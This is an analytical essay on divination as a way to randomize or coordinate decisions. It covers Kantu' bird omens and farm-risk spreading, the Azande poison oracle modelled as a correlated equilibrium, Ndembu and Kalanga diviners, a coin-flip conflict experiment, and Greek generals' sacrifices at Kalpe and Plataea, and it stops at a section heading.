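Scattering doesn't grow more rice. The average is 8 baskets in every row, and the copying village also averages 8 however often it moves. But the copying village has nothing to eat one year in five. The scattered village always has at least 5 baskets per household, so nobody there starves if a family can survive on 5.

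Floods, unlike the caribou in the hunting game, don't depend on where people go, so copying is dangerous here only because the households would all fail together.

The benefit also depends on sharing. Each field still fails one year in five, so a household that had to live off its own field would be no safer in the scattered village. Klenk reports that the village as a whole usually produced a surplus, part of which went to households whose own harvest had fallen short. This custom seems at least as important as the bird omens, though without scattered fields there would be nothing to share in a flood year.

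The households don't need chance to scatter, either. If each of the 20 tossed a coin, at least six would plant on each ground in about 96% of years, but a headman who sent ten to each would do better. *Why Be Random?*, a philosophical article, finds only two compelling reasons to randomize. One is that the best-looking option a person knows of happens to involve it, and the other is that a limited memory can make a random device useful. The first could apply to the Kantu' if bird omens were the best way they had of spreading out. The omens assigned plots without a meeting, whereas a headman's plan requires somebody with the authority to tell families where to farm, and the families he sends to the less popular ground may object.

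Variety can lower the average harvest. Suppose droughts come only one year in ten, while floods still come one year in five. A village entirely on the hill now averages 9 baskets per household, and a village split evenly averages 8.5. The split village gives up half a basket per household each year as a kind of insurance. This may well be worthwhile, but the better people can judge which ground is safer, the more they lose by ignoring that judgement.

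### How much freedom the farmers had

Klenk reports that each household read the birds by its own "arbitrary interpretation", with many varied additional rules and caveats. This gave farmers plenty of room to find the answer they wanted. The Iban go further and deliberately avoid bad omens. During important undertakings, such as moving to a new longhouse or fetching a bride, some of them beat gongs so that nobody can hear an unwelcome bird.

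Persistence alone could undo much of the randomization. Suppose a farmer has a favourite plot, each visit there has an even chance of producing a good omen, and he gives up after three failed visits. He then has a seven in eight chance of getting that plot. If all 20 households favour last year's successful ground and do the same, on average 17 or 18 of them will end up on it. When disaster strikes that ground, the village is left with an average of about 1.25 baskets per household.

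Bending the omens does harm only if people bend them the same way. One farmer may want a field near his mother's house, another may have had a bad dream about the river, and a third may not want the work of felling big trees. If each interprets the birds to suit himself, the choices are not random, but the fields still end up in different places. Manipulation is therefore less of a threat to Dove's theory, which requires only that households not all lean towards the same ground, than to Moore's, which requires hunters to obey the bone. The same reasoning also makes the birds less important, since households with sufficiently different tastes would scatter their fields without them.

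Klenk's summary makes two claims about the extent of the randomness that are hard to reconcile. She writes that the omens mainly randomized the choice of site within the riskiest environments, such as the floodplain, but also that they "completely" randomized the fields by cutting the link between ecological knowledge and the choice of site. If a household first decided to farm the floodplain and then let the birds pick a spot there, its knowledge still guided the bigger decision. The omens would also give less protection, because scattering plots within a floodplain helps only if a flood leaves the higher ones dry.

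Other evidence makes complete randomness seem unlikely. Padoch (1986), in *Agricultural Site Selection Among Permanent Field Farmers*, observes that traditional cultivators usually examine several environmental variables before choosing a site. The Kantu' could be an exception, but a farmer can see how high a plot stands above the river, and it would be odd if he never considered this.

### Dove's larger claim about knowledge

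Dove also drew a lesson that goes beyond spreading risk. In a 1993 passage that Klenk quotes, he contrasts the Kantu' with government officials and development planners. When a harvest fails, planners conclude that they had too little information and try to collect more. In the augural system, failure may mean that people used too much information, responding to patterns in the environment that were not really there, and the remedy is to leave more to chance.

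Dove returned to the omens in "Environmental Uncertainty and Augural Contingency", a chapter of his book *Bitter Shade* (2021). According to the Society for Applied Anthropology's announcement of the book, it is about how cultures in South and Southeast Asia have got around the "curse of consciousness", Dove's term for the paradox that people cannot completely understand an ecosystem they belong to. In this context, bird omens are one of several ways a society limits its confidence in its own understanding.

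This claim needs more evidence than the simpler one. In the example above, a farmer who sees false patterns in the weather does no worse on average than other farmers, because one plot is as good as another. He harms the village only if his neighbours see the same false pattern and follow it to the same ground. To show that knowledge made things worse, Dove would need cases in which farmers who relied on their own judgement had poorer harvests than farmers who followed the birds. The lack of correlation between omens and harvests shows that the birds were a poor guide, but not whether the farmers' own judgement was better.

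Klenk goes further and suggests that foresters might randomize how they manage the most uncertain parts of a forest. But a forestry department could plan the same variety and then check which methods worked.

### Whether the benefit kept the practice going

Elster would ask how a benefit to the village led households to go on consulting the birds. The households probably didn't notice the benefit. In the example, each field fails one year in five whether households copy one another or scatter, so a household that looked back over its own harvests would see no improvement. The gain appears only in the village's total, and only in bad years.

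Self-interest doesn't obviously lead households to follow the omens either. A family that believes the hill is safer does best to plant there, while still counting on its neighbours' surplus if it is wrong. If every family reasons like this, they all plant on the hill. Something has to keep people following the omens against their own judgement, and belief in the birds is the obvious candidate.

Selection among villages is more promising. At the odds in the example, a copying village has about a one in nine chance of going ten years without losing its whole crop. Such villages might have broken up or joined their neighbours, while those with bird omens lasted and passed on their customs. Real disasters were presumably rarer and less complete, and hungry people could gather wild food or borrow rice, but selection could still have worked slowly.

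But nobody seems to have compared villages with and without the omens. According to Schulson, most swidden farmers elsewhere do not choose their fields by watching birds, and many also face unpredictable rain. Within Borneo, the Iban and the Kenyah had bird omens too, but neighbouring and related peoples could have inherited or borrowed the custom for reasons that had nothing to do with floods.

The omens could also have survived because farmers overestimated how well they predicted harvests, the kind of error Hong and Henrich simulated. In the example, a good harvest follows a favourable omen four times in five simply because most years are good.

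Mongabay reports that Iban elders, who teach the young about omen birds in an Indigenous school, find this harder as younger people leave to study elsewhere. This doesn't show whether the custom had lasted because it spread risk. If it had, the custom should fade where families find other insurance. One possible source is rubber, which Dove (1993) discusses in *Smallholder Rubber and Swidden Agriculture in Borneo*, since a family with rubber to sell can buy rice after a flood. But the omens should also fade if young people stop believing in them. To tell these explanations apart, we would need to know whether the omens lasted longer in villages that still depended on their own rice.

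### One omen for everybody

Dove's argument works only because each household took its own omens. If a headman took a single omen for the whole village and everyone obeyed it, his choice between the river and the hill could be as random as a coin toss, but all 20 households would still plant on the same ground and lose everything together one year in five. The village would be no better protected than if it had copied what succeeded last year.

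A single reading cannot both coordinate people and spread their risk, because coordination requires them all to get the same answer. This limits what the Kantu' case can explain about rulers. A king who consults a diviner about a war gets one answer for his whole army, so even a random answer doesn't spread the risk.

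## Quarrels and house sites in African villages: a shared coin or a reader of opinion

If two quarrelling neighbours accept the same answer, their quarrel is over, even if the answer is wrong. Giving everyone the same answer may help settle disputes, though it is no use for spreading risk. The economist Peter Leeson argues in *Oracles* (2014) that the Azande poison oracle worked like a coin toss that both parties agreed to obey. Some anthropologists have argued instead that African diviners gave the verdict most people already favoured, or approved a change already under way. Both accounts are about coordination, but they disagree about what determined the answer.

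### A dead fowl and an apology

Leeson relies mainly on Evans-Pritchard's fieldwork among the Azande in the late 1920s. Azande courts dealt with adultery, murder and theft, but not with smaller resentments such as rivalry at a dance, careless words that someone had repeated, or a song that a man thought was about him. A court can do little about these, since nobody has an enforceable right not to be offended.

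The Azande dealt with such resentments indirectly, through witchcraft. When a man's crop failed or his wife fell ill, he assumed that a witch was responsible, suspected a neighbour who disliked him, and put the neighbour's name to the oracle. If the oracle convicted the neighbour, a messenger laid the wing of the dead fowl on the ground in front of him. The neighbour said he was very sorry and hadn't known he was doing any harm, and blew water from his mouth as a sign of goodwill. If the oracle cleared him, the man who had suspected him became friendly again.

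An accusation of witchcraft usually did little lasting harm. The Azande thought that most people were witches and that most witches didn't know it, so they cared only whether a witch was causing trouble at the moment.

### The quarrel as a game

In Leeson's model, two equally strong neighbours have offended each other. Each can press his claim by insisting on an apology, or yield by giving one. If one presses and the other yields, the one who presses gets y, which is positive, and the other gets 0. If both yield, each gets y/2. If both press, the quarrel gets worse and each gets x, which is negative. With y = 2 and x = −1, the results are as follows, with A's result first in each pair.

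| | B presses | B yields |
|---|---|---|
| A presses | −1, −1 | 2, 0 |
| A yields | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

If both neighbours yield, each gets 1, but either could get 2 by pressing instead. It would be stable for one to press and the other to yield, but they have no way within the game to decide who does which. Leeson therefore assumes that without an oracle each chooses at random. If A presses with probability p, B gets 2 − 3p on average from pressing and 1 − p from yielding. These are equal when p = 1/2, so each neighbour presses half the time, all four outcomes are equally likely, and each neighbour averages 0.5.

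Now suppose they toss a coin. Heads means A presses and B yields, and tails means the reverse. Each gets 2 half the time and 0 the other half, for an average of 1. Neither gains by breaking this rule if he expects the other to follow it. If the coin lands heads, A gets 2 by pressing and only 1 by yielding. If it lands tails, he gets 0 by yielding and −1 by pressing. Game theorists call this a correlated equilibrium, a state in which everyone does best by following a shared signal, provided the others follow it too. The neighbours gain because the coin keeps them from both pressing, which would happen a quarter of the time without it.

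A signal can be stable without being random. If the village had a rule that the younger man always yields, he would do best to obey it in each quarrel. But he would average 0, less than the 0.5 he could expect with no rule, so he would have good reason to reject it. A signal that favours him with probability r gives him 2r on average, so he gains from it only if r is above 1/4. The same is true for his neighbour, so with these numbers both gain from any signal that favours each of them more than a quarter of the time.

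In general, r has to be at least −x/(y − 2x). If each neighbour lost 10 in a clash instead of 1, the threshold would rise to about 0.45, and only a nearly fair signal would suit both. People who dread a fight rarely press, so they already average 0.91 without a signal and have little to gain from one. In the model, therefore, the oracle helps most in petty quarrels, where people are otherwise fairly willing to clash.

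A perfectly fair signal is acceptable to both sides whatever the numbers, and Leeson thinks the Azande had one. Their double test has even odds if the two birds are equally likely to die. Evans-Pritchard watched 49 fowls take the poison, and 22 died. At that rate, about half of all double tests would give a valid verdict, so each answer would take about four fowls on average.

### Where the Azande depart from the model

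The oracle can settle a quarrel only if yielding is better than fighting. A Zande who yielded gave a conventional apology for something he had supposedly done without knowing it. If yielding had meant losing his property or his good name, it would have been worth far less than 0 to him, and he might well have preferred to fight.

Leeson thinks the oracle also depended on people trusting it completely. The game above requires only that the neighbours expect each other to obey, as with a football coin toss, but trust matters more if one of them acts first. Suppose the oracle clears B, so that A should yield, but A presses anyway. B now gets −1 if he presses too and 0 if he yields. If B does what is best for him, he yields, and A gets 2 for disobeying. Leeson answers in a note that if B has so much faith in the oracle that he will press whatever A does, A does better to yield.

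A more serious difficulty is that two people toss the coin in the model, while among the Azande one man consulted the oracle about a neighbour, who might never learn that he had been suspected. Leeson treats the accuser's return to friendliness as a kind of apology, and gives it the same value as the accused man's explicit one. But dropping a private suspicion is surely easier than apologizing to someone who has just sent a dead bird's wing. If the accuser loses nothing by dropping his suspicion, consulting the oracle gives him an even chance of an apology at no risk to his pride.

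He also chose which names to put to the oracle. If he asked about three enemies in turn, and each had a 1/2 chance of being convicted, the chance that at least one would be convicted was 7/8. Each verdict would be random, but it would always concern someone he already disliked.

It is also unclear how many quarrels the oracle ended. Evans-Pritchard reported that people accepted its judgements as final, which is good evidence that they obeyed it, but Leeson has no figures on how often people used it or how many conflicts remained. He relies partly on the economist George Stigler's remark that practices found to be inadequate will not survive among rational people. Hong and Henrich's simulation undermines that inference.

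### Verdicts that follow the group

The Ndembu of what is now Zambia used a method that left much more room for interpretation. In *Revelation and Divination in Ndembu Ritual* (1975), the anthropologist Victor Turner describes diviners who shook a basket of small objects and interpreted those that came to the top. Each object had several meanings. A smooth piece of glass called Tears could stand for mourning, or for a dream in which a dead relative brought bad luck. A diviner who had guessed what his clients were thinking could probably interpret the objects to match without cheating.

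In a 1968 book, Turner argued that diviners used their clients' responses to discover the current tensions in the group, then settled on a verdict that "accords with the view of the majority of the clients" (quoted in Hong). The group could then deal with the conflict through its usual procedures.

One object in the basket seems well suited to a divided audience. According to Muchona, a diviner whom Turner interviewed, a stone from a waterfall stood for confusion. If it came up with a run of other objects, the diviner told his clients that they had come with confusion and asked them to stop it. He said a sorcerer might have caused it by giving some of them medicine. This would have let him delay a verdict until he had a clearer idea of what they would accept.

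In 1963, George Park made a related argument about house sites. Choosing where to build often meant choosing whether to stay near one's kin. A man who announced that he wanted to live further from his brothers would invite awkward questions about what was wrong with them. If a diviner chose the distant site, the man could leave without rejecting anybody. Hong quotes Park's description of the diviner's approval as "a legitimating sanction upon a process of structural realignment", meaning that it made a change in family ties acceptable. This is a practical use of what Boyer calls ostensive detachment, since the family could attribute the choice to the divination and not to the man.

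A coin toss could also make the move impersonal, but it would send away some men who were happy where they were and keep others beside brothers they couldn't stand. Park argues that divination eased a realignment already under way, which makes most sense if diviners usually chose sites that suited the people involved. If they often sent contented men away, divination would be breaking up families, not just making the break easier.

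### Why the two accounts conflict

Suppose seven of ten villagers blame A for a dispute and three blame B. A diviner who follows the majority names A every time. A fair coin names A half the time, and when it names B, most of the villagers have to accept a verdict they think is wrong. The same procedure can't both give an independent random answer and reliably express what the group thinks.

A fairly small number of records could show whether a diviner was acting as a shared coin or reading opinion. If there are two possible answers, the chance that a fair coin agrees with the majority ten times in a row is 1 in 1,024. But somebody would have to write down people's opinions before the reading. Those who accept a verdict may decide afterwards that they had always suspected the person it named, which would make almost any diviner look like a good judge of opinion.

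The two methods also treat unpopular people very differently. A man with few friends wins half of his quarrels if a coin decides them, and hardly any if the majority does. In the game above, he would average about 0 when the majority decides, so he would rather have no diviner. But he may not have that choice, because if he defies the verdict he faces most of the village instead of one neighbour, and he could lose far more than 1. Everyone may therefore obey a verdict that follows opinion, but because most of the village backs it rather than because it is fair.

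Such a verdict can make a difference even if most people already agreed with it. Each villager may have suspected A privately without knowing that the others did too. After a public reading, they all know that the others share their suspicion, and they can act together.

The size of the penalty may help explain which method people could use. A guilty verdict from the Azande oracle usually required only an apology. Among the Ndembu, according to Muchona, a dead person's relatives took the supposed sorcerer's belongings. Someone facing that loss would have little reason to accept a coin toss, but he might give in if most people were against him. This is a conjecture, and it ignores differences between the two societies' chiefs and courts. It does fit Leeson's model, which works only where people lose little by yielding.

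### Who could influence the answer

Leeson's best evidence that the poison oracle was hard to influence is the way the Azande ran it. The questioner said beforehand what the fowl's death would mean, and people with a stake in the answer sat a few feet away and largely directed the operator. Evans-Pritchard saw fowls both die and survive against the operator's interests. The procedure left people little control over the verdict once they had chosen a name to put to the oracle.

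The Kalanga of Botswana also used a device that looks random, but with different results. *The Superabundance of Understanding* (Werbner 1973) describes divination with four pieces of ivory or wood, each with a marked and an unmarked side. The client, not the diviner, shook and threw them. The sixteen possible casts had standard names, such as Endurance and Fatigue. If each piece was equally likely to land either way up, the throw was as fair as four coin tosses.

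Yet, as with the Naskapi bone, a random device did not guarantee a random decision. At the home sessions Werbner recorded, where the diviner and his clients were all neighbours or kin, they argued about what the casts meant. In one session, a cast called Tagging After raised an awkward suspicion, and the diviner played it down by pointing out that the related casts needed to confirm it had not come up. A session usually had no more than seven throws, so at least nine of the sixteen casts were usually missing, which gave a diviner many missing casts to cite. People also met afterwards and sometimes revived an interpretation that the group had rejected during the session.

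Yes-or-no answers don't entirely solve this problem, because the person asking still decides what a yes implies and what to ask next. *Professor Garfinkel Visits the Soothsayers* compares divination to an experiment by the sociologist Harold Garfinkel, in which people who received random replies to their questions took them as real answers and thought they saw an argument behind them.

The Azande had a second method that fits the opinion account better. Werbner, drawing on Evans-Pritchard, describes public performances at which hired witchfinders spoke in disconnected phrases and hints. The client filled in the gaps from his own suspicions, and either man could later deny having meant anyone in particular. So neither account has to explain all divination, even within one society. The shared-coin account fits the poison oracle, while the opinion account fits the witchfinders and divination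 among the Kalanga and the Ndembu.

Ndembu clients did try to stop diviners from just repeating the clients' own opinions. Muchona told Turner that clients denied true statements and hid an arrow near the path to see if the diviner could find it. He also advised people to choose a distant diviner, since a local one might have ties to the suspect or to the people asking, and said that even a diviner would consult a distant colleague if one of his own relatives died. These precautions make sense if people wanted the truth, as Hong and Henrich argue.

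But the precautions may have had the opposite effect. A diviner from far away knew little about the village, so he had to learn about it from his clients, and the best way to see through their denials was to read people well. Clients also paid more for success. According to Muchona, the old fee for divining about a death was twenty-four yards of cloth plus a slave or at least one gun, but a diviner who failed to name the dead person got only twenty yards of cloth. By testing for accuracy, clients may therefore have rewarded diviners who could detect what the clients already believed. This is the kind of feedback Elster asked for, and nobody need have intended it. The opinions that counted, though, were probably those of the people who made the journey, who may not have spoken for the whole village.

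An Ndembu accused of sorcery could also seek a second verdict by appealing to a chief's poison test. If the test cleared him, Muchona said, people regarded both verdicts as true and the diviner kept his fee. Accepting both verdicts is odd if divination is a method for finding facts, but it ends the dispute without disgracing anyone. A subchief gave Turner a different account, in which the chief ordered the diviner to return the cloth.

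In the subchief's version, the accused was found innocent only if three chickens in a row survived. If each bird died half the time, this would clear only one person in eight. For the accused to have an even chance, each bird would have to die only about one time in five. The result therefore depended heavily on the strength of the poison, an effect that the Azande double test largely cancels out. Anyone the test cleared owed the chief a payment, such as two goats, a gun or two slaves, so he had a reason to prefer weak poison, though neither informant accused chiefs of using it.

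Appeals also weaken the coin account. If a fair coin favours the accuser half the time, and a fair appeal reverses half of those verdicts, he wins only a quarter of his quarrels. In the game above he then averages 0.5, the same as with no oracle, so a single free appeal for the accused would remove the accuser's reason to take part. This was less of a problem for the Azande, since Leeson mentions the chief's oracle mainly as a way to decide between two neighbours whose oracles had each blamed the other.

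### Coin flips between equals and unequals

Laboratory experiments can show whether people will let chance settle a conflict when nobody thinks the device knows anything. Kimbrough, Sheremeta and Shields (2014), in *Parity Promotes Peace*, had 180 students compete in pairs for a prize worth 100 points. Each could spend points to raise their chance of winning, and lost those points win or lose. In some sessions, the two players could agree to let a fair computerized coin award the prize instead of competing.

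One player was always stronger, so each point that player spent counted for more. When the ratio was 1.5 to 1, the stronger player could expect 36 points from a fight, after subtracting the points spent, and 50 from the coin. When it was 4 to 1, the stronger player could expect 64 from a fight and should have refused the coin. In theory, the stronger side should accept the coin only when the ratio is below about 2.4 to 1, and the weaker side should always accept it.

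| | Strength 1.5 to 1 | Strength 4 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted share of rounds with a fight when a coin was available | 0% | 100% |
| Actual share | 40% | 63% |
| Average points left after both sides' spending, no coin available | 44.9 | 54.8 |
| Average points left, coin available | 75.8 | 76.1 |

The coin raised the points left over by 69% for near-equal pairs and by 39% for unequal pairs. The stronger players in unequal pairs refused it 60% of the time, compared with 33% in near-equal pairs, and they refused more often as the session went on. Still, many strong players accepted the coin even though they could have expected more from fighting, whereas the theory predicted that it would fail when one side was much stronger.

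The experiment made the coin's result binding, which matters because a player who has just lost the toss has 0 and could expect to gain something by breaking the agreement and fighting. In Leeson's game, the loser does best to obey, because a fight leaves both sides worse off than yielding. A coin can therefore settle a petty quarrel by itself, but a dispute over land or cattle would probably need someone to enforce the result. In a later experiment without binding agreements, people often kept to the result anyway, and groups that had chosen to pay for the procedure did so more reliably. A Zande consultation was also costly, since it required fowls and scarce poison, but only one side paid.

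Inequality also limits the Azande case. If one neighbour is strong enough to gain 1 point from a clash instead of losing 1, he will ignore any oracle that tells him to yield, unless his faith in it or fear of other people stops him. Custom barred nearly all women from the poison oracle, so a wife who suspected her husband would have had to find a kinsman willing to consult it for her. Poorer men had to persuade a relative or a chief's deputy to do the same. Leeson accepts that quarrels involving women and the poor were among the most likely to go unresolved, though he thinks trust in the oracle kept richer men from manipulating it. His account of the oracle as a shared coin is therefore most convincing for quarrels between married householders of similar standing.

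## Greek commanders who waited for good omens

Before he marched or fought, a Greek general normally had an animal killed and looked for signs of what the gods advised. He then had to get thousands of armed men to accept the answer. If the signs were bad, he waited, sometimes for days and sometimes with no food left in the camp. Historians disagree about why generals did this. They may have arranged the signs to suit plans they had already made, used them to keep quarrelsome troops together, or simply wanted the gods' advice.

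### The two sacrifices

The Greeks called the signs from the main sacrifice *hiera*. To read them, someone killed an animal, usually a sheep, and examined the shape, colour and texture of its liver (Flower 2016, *Piety in Xenophon's Theory of Leadership*). Almost anyone could do this, but the opinion of a professional seer, or *mantis*, carried more weight. The general asked about a particular action. If the first victim gave bad signs, he could sacrifice a second and then a third, but no more that day.

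The other sacrifice, the *sphagia*, came just before battle. The historian Matthew Dillon describes it in *Xenophon sacrificed on account of an expedition*. A seer, armed like the soldiers around him, stabbed a goat or ram through the neck. There was no altar, fire or meal, and nobody examined the organs. Dillon infers, largely from scenes in Greek tragedy, that the seer judged the omen by how the blood spurted. The Spartans usually made the sacrifice when they first saw the enemy, while other Greeks tended to wait until the two sides were about to clash.

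An army was not to attack after bad *sphagia*. Bad *hiera* ruled out only the action in question, so a general could consider a different one. In Herodotus's *Histories*, the Spartan king Cleomenes got bad signs for crossing a river into the territory of Argos. He praised the river for not betraying its countrymen, marched his army to the coast, and went round by sea.

Spartan kings also sacrificed at their own border, and bad signs there could end a campaign. In 416 BCE, Dillon notes, the Spartans turned back from an expedition to Argos, and their supporters in the city suffered for it. The decision still belonged to the commander, and in Plato's dialogue *Laches* the rule is that the general commands the seer.

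### Five days at Kalpe

Xenophon's *Anabasis* gives the fullest account of a long wait. Xenophon was a general in a Greek mercenary army that Cyrus the Younger, a Persian prince, had hired for a revolt against his brother, the king. Cyrus died in battle, and the Greeks had to make their own way home. In 400 BCE they reached Kalpe, a harbour on the southern coast of the Black Sea. They had recently split into three groups, and the Arcadians, who had wanted their own command, had lost many men. After the groups reunited, the soldiers voted to execute anyone who proposed dividing the army again.

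The army had no ships and little food, so the generals planned to leave by land. They sacrificed, and the signs were bad. Some soldiers claimed that Xenophon wanted to keep the army there and found a city, and so had persuaded the seer, Arexion, to report bad signs. Xenophon announced that anyone could watch the next day's sacrifice, and he asked any seer in the army to help inspect the animals.

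On the second day, three sacrificed animals gave bad signs for leaving. The food had run out and the soldiers were angry, so Xenophon proposed asking only about a trip to find provisions. News that a Spartan governor was on his way with ships persuaded the army to stay, but it still needed food. Three more animals were sacrificed for that trip, and the signs were bad again. Men came to Xenophon's tent to tell him they had no food, but he still refused to lead them out.

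Nearly the whole army came to watch on the third day. Xenophon suggested that the enemy might be close, and that the signs might improve if the men left their baggage on a defensible headland and went out ready to fight. The soldiers shouted that there was no need to go there and that he should hurry up and sacrifice. There were no sheep left, so they bought a bullock that was pulling a wagon. Xenophon asked Cleanor, an Arcadian general, to look for anything encouraging in it, but these signs were bad too.

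Another general, Neon, then offered to lead anyone who wanted food to nearby villages. About 2,000 men went with him. While they were scattering to plunder, cavalry of the Persian governor Pharnabazus attacked and killed at least 500 of them. Xenophon sacrificed another wagon bullock and went to the rescue with all the men under thirty.

The next morning the army moved to the headland after all and dug a trench across the approach. Xenophon reports that a ship then arrived with barley, wine and animals for sacrifice. His next sacrifice gave good signs at once, and Arexion saw an eagle on the lucky side. The army marched out, buried its dead, met the enemy and won.

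| Day | Purpose of the sacrifice | Victims | Signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Leaving Kalpe | Number not given | Bad |
| 2 | Leaving Kalpe | 3 | Bad |
| 2 | Fetching food | 3 | Bad |
| 3 | Fetching food | 1 bullock | Bad |
| 3 | Rescuing Neon's men | 1 bullock | Not given |
| 5 | Marching out | 1 | Good |
| 5 | Fighting | 1 | Good |

At least eight sacrificed animals in a row therefore gave bad signs. Dillon points out that six of them died on one day, twice the daily limit Flower describes. Either the limit applied to each question separately or Xenophon broke it, but in both cases he got three more tries by changing the question.

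The rescue departed further from the rules. Xenophon had refused to lead hungry men out against bad signs, but he went to help Neon's men on a day when the signs were still bad. Dillon notes that when Xenophon describes the bullock he sacrificed before leaving, he uses the word for *sphagia*, not the word for the earlier sacrifices. With survivors stranded in the hills, he used the quicker rite and left, and he doesn't say what signs it gave.

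### Silanus and the secret plan

The soldiers had some reason to suspect Xenophon. Earlier that year, he had thought of founding a city on the Black Sea coast. Before telling the soldiers, he sacrificed to ask the gods about it and brought in Silanus, who had been Cyrus's seer. Silanus wanted to go home, and he still had the 3,000 darics, a fortune in Persian gold, that Cyrus had given him for correctly predicting that the king would not fight within ten days. He told the troops that Xenophon meant to settle them there to win a name and power for himself.

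Xenophon had to defend himself before the whole army. He said he had asked the gods only whether to raise the plan at all. Silanus had reported that the signs were favourable on the main point but also showed a plot against Xenophon. Xenophon accused Silanus himself of the plot. He also claimed that Silanus had answered honestly on the main point because Silanus knew that Xenophon had watched enough sacrifices to read the signs himself.

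Xenophon dropped the plan, and the soldiers voted to go home together and put any deserter on trial. When Silanus protested that people should be free to leave, they threatened to punish him if he tried. Silanus later hired a ship and slipped away.

If Xenophon's account is accurate, a commander who knew how to read a liver could keep a seer fairly honest about a yes or no, but not about the seer's other claims. The seer Silanus did his damage simply by telling people what Xenophon had asked, without reporting a false omen.

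The episode also suggests that commanders wanted information. Cyrus paid for a correct prediction that the king wouldn't fight within ten days. As Flower explains, he misused it by assuming that the king wouldn't fight at all if he didn't fight in that time, and the battle caught him unprepared. Xenophon consulted the gods before he had any audience to impress. If he had only wanted a good sign to mention later in a speech, a public sacrifice would have served him better.

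### Ten days at Plataea

In 479 BCE an alliance of Greek cities under the Spartan Pausanias faced a Persian army under Mardonius at Plataea, in central Greece. Herodotus reports that both sides used Greek seers, who found the signs good for defending but bad for crossing the river Asopus and attacking first. So both armies waited. Dillon calls this the only known case of two facing armies delaying battle for so long on religious grounds.

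The advice was tactically sound because, as Livius's *Herodotus, bk 9, logos 26* points out, whichever army attacked would have to move away from its water supply. But waiting suited Mardonius less and less because, Herodotus says, Greek reinforcements kept arriving. His cavalry captured a supply train of 500 animals, but the Greek army still grew.

Mardonius's seer, Hegesistratus, had good reason to want a Persian victory. The Spartans had once imprisoned him and condemned him to death, and Herodotus says that he worked hard for Mardonius because he hated them and was well paid. But his sacrifices gave no favourable signs for an attack. On the eleventh day Mardonius lost patience. Herodotus has him argue that the Persians should ignore the sacrifices and fight, rather than "seek to wring good from them".

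On the day of the battle, the Spartans and their neighbours from Tegea stood under Persian arrows while their sacrifices kept giving bad signs. Many died, and Pausanias prayed to the goddess Hera. According to Herodotus, the Tegeans charged while he was still praying, the signs turned good immediately after the prayer, and the Spartans then charged too.

The timing of the good omens is suspicious. Pausanias may have been waiting for the right moment to attack, or the Tegeans' charge may have left him little choice. Dillon thinks the story needs no such explanation. Soldiers in recent centuries have stood still while men died around them, and in 389 BCE the Spartan king Agesilaus was sacrificing while the enemy wounded his men. These examples make it believable that the Spartans waited, but they don't explain why the signs changed when they did. That might have been chance, since a seer who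 keeps sacrificing animals will probably see a good sign eventually.

### Did generals arrange the signs?

The specific accusation against Xenophon at Kalpe is weak. He might have wanted bad signs for leaving if he hoped to found a city there, but he had no such reason to want bad signs for fetching food, which settlers would also need. Letting witnesses attend the sacrifice also made fraud riskier. This doesn't rule out fraud, because most soldiers couldn't read a liver, and Xenophon doesn't report what any visiting seer thought.

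More plausibly, he feared the enemy's cavalry and could not simply order hungry men to stay in camp. Bad signs would have helped him keep them there, provided they believed in the signs. On the third day he proposed leaving the baggage on the headland and marching out ready to fight. The army did roughly this on the fifth day, and the first animal sacrificed gave good signs. Perhaps Arexion read the liver more favorably now that the army had a sensible plan. But the army also had fresh animals by then, and liver disease in the camp's dwindling flock may explain the eight earlier failures.

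Other cases are harder to explain as omens arranged to suit the commanders. Flower writes that the same army's generals wanted to plunder the Tibarenians, a people on the Black Sea coast with weak forts. After many animal sacrifices, all the seers declared that the gods would not allow it, and the generals accepted gifts and moved on. In 399 BCE the Spartan commander Dercylidas, though in a great hurry, delayed an attack on a city for four days because the omens were bad.

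One general pattern does support the view that the signs were arranged. Dillon observes that the Spartans sometimes abandoned a campaign at the border after bad signs, but that signs usually turned out well once two armies had met. Seers may have been less strict when the army could no longer go home and a bad answer could get everyone killed. But the same pattern could arise without any leniency if seers who got a bad sign at the last minute sacrificed another goat.

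### Raphals's argument from repetition

Lisa Raphals, who compared divination in early China and ancient Greece in a 2013 book, thinks Greek generals wanted more from sacrifices than morale or agreement, because they sacrificed again even after getting a good sign. As Hong and Henrich report her argument, a leader who wanted only morale or agreement would have had no reason to do this.

An obvious objection is that the commanders mostly repeated sacrifices after *bad* signs. In the procedure Flower describes, the first good sign ended the consultation. Like a Kantu' farmer who keeps going back to his favourite plot, a leader who tries again after each bad sign will get permission sooner or later. If half of all victims give good signs, six tries over two days will produce at least one good sign about 98% of the time. Mardonius's remark about wringing good from the sacrifices suggests that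 Greeks knew of this objection.

A leader who tried again only after bad signs may still have been sincere. Suppose he believes that a victim gives good signs 70% of the time when a plan is sound and 30% of the time when it is not, independently of other victims. If he allows three tries, a sound plan gets a good sign 97% of the time and an unsound one 66% of the time. He therefore learns little from a good sign, but three bad signs in a row are nearly thirteen times as likely for an unsound plan (34%) as for a sound one (under 3%). The rule makes sense if he thinks delay does serious harm and wants to stop only after a strong warning. A general might also think that the gods' answer changes from day to day, as the enemy's position does.

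Raphals's argument is stronger where people risked losing a good sign. A Spartan king who got good signs at home sacrificed again at the border, where bad signs could send him back in front of his whole army. If he had wanted only to encourage his men, the second sacrifice would have been a needless risk. Xenophon twice sacrificed two animals in one consultation, once about taking sole command of the army and once about staying with a Thracian prince. Flower infers that he used the two animals to ask opposite questions, as in the Azande double test, which would check the answer's accuracy but do nothing for morale.

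The episode at Kalpe also counts against the idea that Xenophon only wanted a good sign to show his men. If that was all he wanted, and he could influence the result, he would probably not have let his soldiers go hungry while they watched seven sacrifices fail over two days. Although he wanted true advice, he also used good signs when he had them. In the battle at the end of the episode, he encouraged the troops by reminding them that all the signs were favourable.

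### Omens in a divided army

The army at Kalpe badly needed something to keep it together, because it had just reunited, its soldiers voted on major decisions, and some of them distrusted Xenophon. A sign that everyone could see gave them a common reason to stay or go. Asking Cleanor to inspect the bullock fits this explanation, since he came from the contingent that had broken away.

The signs kept most of the army in camp for a while, but then 2,000 men left with Neon. Obeying was not a correlated equilibrium for a starving soldier who thought the villages were undefended, because he expected to do better by leaving even if everyone else stayed. At Plataea the Tegeans charged before the signs allowed it, and the Spartans followed afterwards.

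Good signs seem to have united people more easily. When the army finally marched out from Kalpe, the generals told Neon's division to guard the camp. Xenophon says the men began to desert Neon because they were ashamed to stay behind while the others went. But the army had food by then and 500 dead to bury, so the signs may have had little to do with the men's decision to join the march.

Omens gave a commander only limited protection from his own men. Later in the *Anabasis*, a would-be general called Coeratadas failed to get good omens on his first day and handed out no rations. The next day, Xenophon writes, he was standing at the altar, about to sacrifice again, when three officers told him to stop, because he would not lead the army unless he fed it.

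### Who wrote the accounts

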